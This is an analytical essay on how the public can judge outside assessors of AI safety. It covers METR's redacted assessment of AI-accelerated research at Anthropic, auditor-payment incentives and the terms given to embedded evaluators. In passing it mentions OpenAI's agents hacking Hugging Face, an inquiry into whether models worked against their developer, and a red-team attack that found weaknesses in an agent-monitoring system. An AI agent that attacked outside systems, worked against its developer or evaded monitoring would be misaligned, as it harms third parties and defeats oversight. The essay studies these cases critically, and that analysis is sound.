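Someone who knows nothing about engines can still tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car starts. C. Thi Nguyen calls this a litmus test, and argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) that some fields, which he calls cognitive islands, don't have one. His main examples are morality and art. It takes good moral judgement to recognise good moral judgement, so a person with poor judgement will tend to choose poor advisers. They will make her judgement worse, and she will choose even worse advisers next time.

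AI safety is partly an island, a field where outsiders can't check for themselves who is competent. Some failures are visible to anyone. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, non-experts could see that something had gone wrong, and if a certified chatbot keeps telling people to take the wrong medicine, somebody will notice. But the only test outsiders have for a verdict about engineered pandemics is whether a pandemic happens, and they want to know which assessors are competent before then.

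Assessors could make their competence easier for outsiders to judge by publishing dated predictions that anyone can check, such as how well next spring's models will do at particular tasks. Someone who predicts abilities well might still be bad at judging danger, but the public would have more evidence of competence than an assessor's employment history provides.

According to a related argument, discussed in the journal *Diametros* in 2025, a person must be publicly recognized to be an expert. An expert is supposed to help people who know less, and she can't do that if none of them can tell that she knows anything. This is partly right, since a brilliant tester whom no regulator has heard of isn't serving as an expert. But Alemi, the fake psychiatrist, had recognition for two decades, so recognition can't make anyone competent. It seems better to say that a person is worth listening to if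 she is competent, even though people will listen only if they recognize her as an expert.

In AI, assessors get some of their recognition from the companies they assess. KSL reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, singled out METR as a suitable outside evaluator in his September 2026 essay on slowing down AI. METR may be a good choice, but someone who trusts it because Anthropic recommended it can't then rely on it to decide whether to trust Anthropic.

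### AI safety as an expert community

People also get recognition from their own field, so it matters how the field decides who deserves it. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that several overlapping groups merged into one community of experts. These groups shared an interest in effective altruism, the risk of human extinction, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The community then sustained itself by recruiting people and producing research at the same time.

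Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four places where this happens: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A newcomer might read about the danger on a forum, take a charity's advice to work on it, win an essay prize and get a grant from a donor with the same worries. By then she has some standing as an expert, though she never had to convince anyone who doubted that the danger was serious. They think outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate the field's claims, because it mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

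People who fit the description are easy to find. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has been one of the field's biggest funders. The article disclosed that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's primary funder. By November 2026 Cotra was at the evaluator METR. None of this is improper, but a reader who saw the foundation, the magazine and the evaluator agree might mistake their views for three independent opinions.

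People in the field can reasonably reply that anyone who concludes that AI might cause a catastrophe is likely to work on the problem, just as people who worry about cancer become oncologists. So the fact that AI safety researchers are worried and know each other isn't much evidence that they are wrong. The community's history undercuts its verdicts only if its members would have reached them whether or not they were true.

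We can test that by checking whether members disagree when the evidence is poor, and they often do. The complaint about missing control conditions came from a government AI safety institute. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR argued that AI coding tools had more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic could get done, but he began by warning that others at METR disagreed (Kwa, 2026). But people who argue about how fast the danger is growing may still all share an assumption that an outsider would have questioned.

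The same scepticism applies to reassuring verdicts. A developer's staff also recruit one another, share a culture and have a motive to believe that their product is safe, and many own stock in the company.

### Disagreement between equals

Experts face a version of the novice's problem when a colleague disagrees with them. The philosopher David Christensen gave the standard example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that they owe $43 each and the other gets $45. On Christensen's *conciliatory* view, both should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely.

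On the *steadfast* view, at least one of the two friends may keep their original answer. Thomas Kelly has defended a version of this view, arguing that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the first friend added up the bill correctly, the bill still supports $43 despite his friend's mistake.

Kelly is right about the bill, but the first friend can't use this to decide what to do, because someone who had added it up wrong would feel just as sure. Suppose two assessors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 18, and each will be right on about 9 of those. An assessor who stays 90% confident in all 18 cases is badly overconfident, and people who act on her confidence will take risks as if she were right in 90% of those cases when she is right in only half.

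Compromise isn't always right. If one friend says that each person's share is $450, more than the whole bill, the other shouldn't meet him halfway. Friends who disagree about arithmetic can usually settle it with a calculator, and assessors should likewise go back to the test results before they compromise. They should also publish their original opinions, as Kwa did, because a committee that reports only its average hides how divided it was.

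The situation is different when one expert has more evidence. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes between an *analyst expert*, who is better at working out what the evidence shows, and a *database expert*, who simply has more of it. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled, but only one has seen the patient's scan. Normally the other would ask to see it, but if she can't and has nothing to add, she should adopt her colleague's diagnosis rather than split the difference, because his opinion already takes account of everything she knows.

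### METR at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR had seen evidence that nearly everyone else had not, about how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic had therefore set a warning threshold. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development.

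In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" and said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It was less confident than it had been in February. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, the company's best tests had *saturated*, meaning that the models did so well that the tests could no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one.

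Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that, by the company's own measures, AI had not lastingly doubled the speed of development. It adds that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination".

METR, which had done some of that testing, described its own work more modestly. METR (2026) said that it had used the model for 10 business days, with five tasks, and that it had not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold. METR wrote the first draft of this summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. "Consistent with" was a weak claim because five tasks could easily have given the same results whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.7 or 2.2.

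By then METR had already begun a much bigger study. From 12 August to 29 October its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

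The public evidence for this comes mostly from an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an overall judgement that also allows for evidence that doesn't fit easily into a formula. Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7 for another model, and METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October.

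METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this guess very uncertain. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If half the work of building a model consists of waiting for computers, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster.

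Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the doubling, but the team still disagreed considerably, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the assessment in German. METR also found no obstacle likely to stop further progress within a year, but it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

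The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". KSL quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The review doesn't give Anthropic a simple pass or fail, because a company can cross an early warning threshold while the catastrophic risk is still low.

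The figures don't quite show that Anthropic's September statement was false. Rodriguez reports that METR's analysis of Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97, just under 2. The statement was also about speed-up due to AI. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, a total speed-up of 1.9 would include an AI contribution of about 1.7, and the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's contribution reached 2. METR's range includes 2.25, so it is plausible but far from certain that the threshold was crossed.

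The two sides' real disagreement was over how to treat a measurement so close to the threshold. Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed until its measures showed otherwise. This seems backwards for a threshold meant to give early warning, because a developer that waits for clear proof that it has crossed the threshold will usually find out late.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redactions. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". But in the spring METR had assessed the danger of AI agents slipping out of control inside four companies, including Anthropic, and it said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from a few exceptions it noted, no redacted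 information had been important to its conclusions.

METR said the November redactions meant the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal, given how much was at stake. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions more serious, because a competent assessor can simply report evidence that points clearly one way, but readers need to know how it interpreted evidence that doesn't.

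Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work". But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, and that he shared many of them.

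His argument about the roadmap is good. If Anthropic has learned how to double the speed of AI research, people who fear fast progress shouldn't want it to publish the method. But Anthropic would remove many of the same paragraphs whether it was protecting the public or its trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for their benefit. It would help if a few experts with no stake in Anthropic or METR could read the full text in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that Congress should demand to see it.

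McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its thresholds. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in its latest filing for its public share sale that it has now crossed its line, judging by its current pace and what it expects of its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. This supports METR's judgement, though it doesn't settle whether the July models had already crossed the line. It is also not quite an admission against interest, because investors might be pleased to hear that a company's product is improving twice as fast as before.

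### Outside experts without the evidence

Some outside experts still examined the part of the assessment that Anthropic left in. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one of the models in the index, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he thought progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's own estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed the method of analysis. Including models from every developer also gave 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

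The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. As Rodriguez notes, METR did say that the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

Ord made a specific objection that anyone with the scores could examine. Shlegeris replied that better evidence exists and that METR has seen it. Shlegeris may well be right, but because that evidence is redacted, Ord can't check whether it avoids his objection or has the same weakness. Although Ord is an expert, he can only judge whether METR is competent and honest, as the novice had to, using the same five kinds of evidence.

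Bayes' theorem shows where an outside expert's training still helps. Suppose an outside researcher studies the public scores and concludes that the odds of a real doubling are even. She then learns that METR, which has seen all the evidence, thinks the doubling is real. If she thinks METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her odds rise to 4 to 1. If she thinks the figures are 60% and 40%, her odds rise only to 1.5 to 1. Her training helped her set the starting odds. It would also help her choose between 80% and 60% if she could follow METR's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. Without the evidence, she has to guess how reliable METR is, much as a lay person would.

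She should still largely defer, because METR is a database expert and she isn't. Several people did defer. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk professionally, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and said after reading the assessment that he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez writes that many people she trusts changed their minds. But a lay person shouldn't count each of them as separate evidence for the doubling, since they were mostly responding to the same report and hadn't seen the hidden evidence either.

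The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to compare Anthropic's progress with that of other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but his findings convinced him of it. His agreement is stronger evidence because his analysis could have contradicted the result, and he seems to have hoped it would.

On 20 November METR gave people like Tadepalli more evidence to examine. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's staff presented evidence from tests of models that are already public. Outside researchers can run their own tests on those models and argue with METR on equal terms, but they can't do so for the three unreleased models that helped to raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

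## Who pays the assessor, who chooses it and who controls what it publishes

METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided which evidence to cut from the November assessment. In many other industries, the inspected company also pays the inspector. Economists have found that this can have very large effects on inspectors' reports.

### How a seal loses its meaning

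Suppose developers choose and pay their own assessors. An assessor who fails many systems will lose clients to one who fails fewer. After a few years, the lenient assessors have most of the business, and the strict ones have relaxed or closed.

Even if every assessor is honest, a pass can be weaker evidence of safety when the developer chooses which verdict to publish. Suppose there are three assessors like the careful one in the earlier example, who passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer hires them one after another, stops at the first pass and publishes only that. A safe system almost always gets a pass, but an unsafe one also gets a pass about 66% of the time. The published pass raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to about 6.1:1. If only one assessor had been available, a pass would have raised them to 12.7:1.

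Developers with doubtful products may also be more likely to seek a seal, because they can gain more from it than companies that everybody already trusts. Suppose that 80 systems out of 100 are safe, and that the makers of all 20 unsafe systems apply for a seal but only half the makers of safe systems do. An assessor who passes 95% of the safe applicants and 80% of the unsafe ones awards 54 seals, 38 of them to safe systems. So 70% of the systems with a seal are safe, compared with 91% of those without one, and a customer who knew this would avoid systems with the seal. If the careful assessor handled the same applicants, 86% of the systems with a seal would be safe, compared with 75% of the rest.

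Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, found this sort of reversal at TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), he checked which of about half a million popular websites carried the seal. He then compared sites with and without it using ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that downloaded programs from websites and gave the sites email addresses to see how much spam came back. About 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have lowered the odds that a site was trustworthy from 39 to 1 to about 17.5 to 1.

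Edelman still found a gap when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so comparing online shops with hobby pages, which have no use for a privacy seal, can explain at most part of it. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also judged different things, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still offer downloads full of spyware. But most visitors probably took the seal to mean that the site was safe. Edelman didn't find the same problem with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, so a seal needn't attract the worst applicants if it is hard enough to get. In 2014, TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised.

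### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and negotiate the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, those plants were assigned auditors by lottery. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants still chose their own auditors and negotiated the fee.

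Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Of every 100 plants, the auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit, so a plant with a clean report was more likely than not to be breaking the law.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them by lottery while still misreporting on the plants that paid them. This suggests that the false reports had more to do with the payment system than with the auditors' characters. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters,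 who presumably expected the regulator to act now that it could believe the reports.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the lottery, the central fund and the re-checks each contributed to the improvement. The re-checks may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can run the same 520 dangerous requests and check whether it counts as many harmful answers, but it can't re-measure whether a model would help to start a pandemic the way an engineer can take another reading from a chimney.

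### The credit rating agencies

Critics of privately paid AI assessment often point to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans together, sold shares in the bundles, and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (July 2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that when an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the big agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

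The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and an agency that took no money from banks could have made the same mistake. But the banks had no reason to complain about a mistake in their favour, and an agency that corrected it when the others didn't would have lost business.

The American government officially recognised the agencies, but that didn't keep them honest. Scholl's explanation is that an agency lost its fee immediately if it refused a bad bundle, whereas the penalties for approving one were a decade or so away and never big enough to threaten the firm. He adds that governments have hesitated to destroy large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

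### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a 2023 paper that a market in private assessors can work if the government designs it properly. Under their proposal, called *regulatory markets*, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license several private regulators, and require companies to buy regulation from one of them. It could withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the targets. They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them fast enough, while private regulators competing for clients would have a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking.

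Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, introduced a voluntary version in June 2025. A developer that chose to have its system verified would receive some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 kept the verifiers but dropped most of that protection. In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also includes licensed verifiers and which Fathom helped to draft, according to CNBC (2026). Scholl reports Freedman's argument that independent verifiers could keep the technical facts about a system separate from the political choice of what to do about it.

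Scholl objects that verifiers would do only the minimum the government required, and would compete on speed and cost, because "Anything else is bad business." Companies buying AI systems might not object, since they may see light verification as a sign that the developer has concentrated on useful features. A home buyer wants strict fire codes because her own house could burn down, but much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the customer. Scholl also points out that in Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike Fathom's, the private regulator can impose real penalties on a developer short of dropping it as a client.

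Freedman acknowledged to CNBC in October that verifiers who depend on the big laboratories for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff", which he says is why the government has to oversee them. Oversight is a fair answer for harms that show up quickly. If a verifier passes medical chatbots that keep giving bad advice, an official can see the complaints within months and take away its licence. But oversight is a weak answer for rare catastrophes, because a verifier could collect fees for ten years before anyone learned that its tests were useless. The threat of losing a licence also has to be in the law, and the final text of SB 813 no longer includes it.

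One remedy is to assign verifiers at random, as in Gujarat. In 2010 the US Senate voted to do something similar with credit ratings, but the final law replaced it with a study. Scholl thinks random assignment would defeat the purpose of having a market, because verifiers who get the same amount of work whatever they do have no reason to improve.

He is right about a pure lottery, but a lottery can also reward accuracy, as Gujarat's did in its second year by paying accurate auditors more. A government agency could secretly train one model to have a dangerous ability and another, otherwise similar, to lack it, and send both to every verifier. Verifiers who caught the first and passed the second would get more work in the next round. They would then compete to be accurate rather than to please developers, and a verifier who failed every model to look tough would lose work, as would one who passed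 every model. As Kaur warned, however, models trained for this purpose may be easier to catch than a model that hides its abilities.

The more immediate obstacle is the shortage of assessors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A lottery for assigning assessors would pick the same group every time if only one outside group could competently test a model on virology.

### Anthropic's terms

No law assigns assessors to American developers, so the companies have been negotiating their own arrangements. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On the same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

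Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure might prevent leaks, but it would also make it harder for any one assessor to compare the companies, and assessors are scarce.

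Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that past evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text and only removed confidential information. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already loosened by 8 October.

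A week later Anthropic published its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels:

1. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. At the second level, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, and the evaluators may challenge these in public.
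3. The third level has similar publication rights, with access close to an employee's.

METR is at the third level. Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company laptops and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. For METR's November reports, from a study that began in August, its right to require redactions was broader and covered nearly everything that makes an inside assessment worth having.

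SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the first level, so Anthropic can block an outside review of what is probably the most widely feared danger. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic may well have good reasons to start slowly with a new partner, but an assessor that hopes to move up a level has a reason not to annoy the company that makes that decision.

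A company's right to block publication makes even the published reports weaker evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review under an older agreement. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell how many harsher reviews a company has vetoed, because vetoed reviews leave no public record. If a company always blocked failures and published passes, the public would see only passes, however good the assessors were.

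Anthropic's terms are still better than what was normal a year earlier. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded an arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. In May, METR was able to publish both the original and updated versions of its critical review, with an appendix explaining the differences.

### Who pays at Anthropic

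METR's donors are individuals, foundations and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This independent funding may be the only part of METR's position that a company can't take away.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic chose was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Yet Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists four requirements that Anthropic sets for evaluators, one of which is that they not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally.

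Faculty does not appear to meet that requirement. It might do excellent work anyway, and its chief executive told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But a favourable verdict from Faculty should count for less than the same verdict from METR, and an unfavourable one should count for more, because Faculty would have published it against its financial interest. Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and said that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

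### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is roughly what Illinois will require an auditor to check from 2028.

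The agreements differ a lot. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, examining among other things whether models have tried to work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish its findings about models OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI admits that this is narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the primary audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than to an independent assessor.

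Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest criticism, that OpenAI can often approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. A company that chooses whom assessors interview can influence their findings without editing the report. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it disclosed the lawsuit, and the terms it criticises are ones the assessors themselves have described.

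Apollo's rules on publication are more balanced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo can't find records of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it gives employees less reason to risk speaking up.

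### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees at OpenAI already had some reason to be nervous, because the company had shortly before dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets. He denied this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

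OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. OpenAI also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the company believed they had shared confidential information with an outside safety group.

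Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and says it generally keeps such matters private. A company that lets outside evaluators into its offices does need to punish real leaks. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. If they don't know which conversation with an evaluator got their colleagues fired, it is safer for them to talk to evaluators less. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

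Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but it hasn't. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. The November agreement followed.

### What METR held back

METR has been unusually frank about how its relations with companies shape its reports, most clearly in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information. All four stayed, so this option may have done no harm, although readers can't know whether a fifth company joined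 and left.

METR let the companies remove private information and mentioned a removal only if it thought the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting removals. METR wrote that in some cases it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or a regulator would find them especially useful.

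Something similar happened with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They had so much to read that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by the worry that a harsh report would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

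This worry is reasonable, because the public would learn less overall if one blunt report meant that no company ever let an investigator in again. But the same reasoning would apply to every report METR writes about a company it hopes to visit again, so readers should assume that METR's criticism is somewhat gentler than its private opinion. METR took no money from OpenAI for this work, which suggests that assessors face pressure to soften criticism even when the company isn't paying them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

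### Who could pay and choose instead

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't settle who pays the assessor, who chooses it or who controls what it publishes. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, outside review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring it business, though that doesn't make them bad. The table compares her proposal with the alternatives.

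| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | The developer | The developer | A harsh assessor may lose the client |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | The developer | A harsh assessor may lose access |
| Desai's accredited assessors | The developer | The developer | Accreditation tests skill and procedure, but the client can still leave |
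| Fathom's licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, from an approved list | Verifiers may compete to be lenient |
| A lottery, as in Gujarat | A central fund | Chance | It needs enough assessors and results that somebody can re-check |

Accreditation would help with incompetent assessors, but it wouldn't have stopped the auditors in Gujarat, who knew how to measure smoke and misreported it anyway. American accounting has had a version of accreditation since 2002, when Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Fees on those companies pay for the board, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. But the companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

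A central fund wouldn't be hard to finance. A levy of 1% on $10 billion of investment in AI laboratories would raise $100 million, more than the $71 million in METR's latest round of commitments. Government money would also work, but a president who disliked an assessor's verdicts could cut it off. A levy fixed by statute would be safer, and a board independent of both the companies and the White House could spend it.

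Even with independent funding, assessors would still depend on developers for access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners. An AI assessor with the same legal right of entry could publish an unflattering claim without worrying about losing access. Developers would then need a way to appeal, because a company whose safe system was wrongly assessed could no longer switch assessors.

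## Whether public trust follows the quality of the verdict

An assessor with secure funding and a legal right of entry would still do little good if people trusted its verdicts no more than anyone else's. In the earlier example, a pass from the careful assessor was much better evidence of safety than a pass from the lax one, so people who trust both passes equally must be wrong about at least one. Their trust isn't warranted even when the system is safe, because they would have trusted a nearly worthless verdict just as much. They also give developers a reason to hire the lax assessor, whose seal is easier to get and helps sell just as many products.

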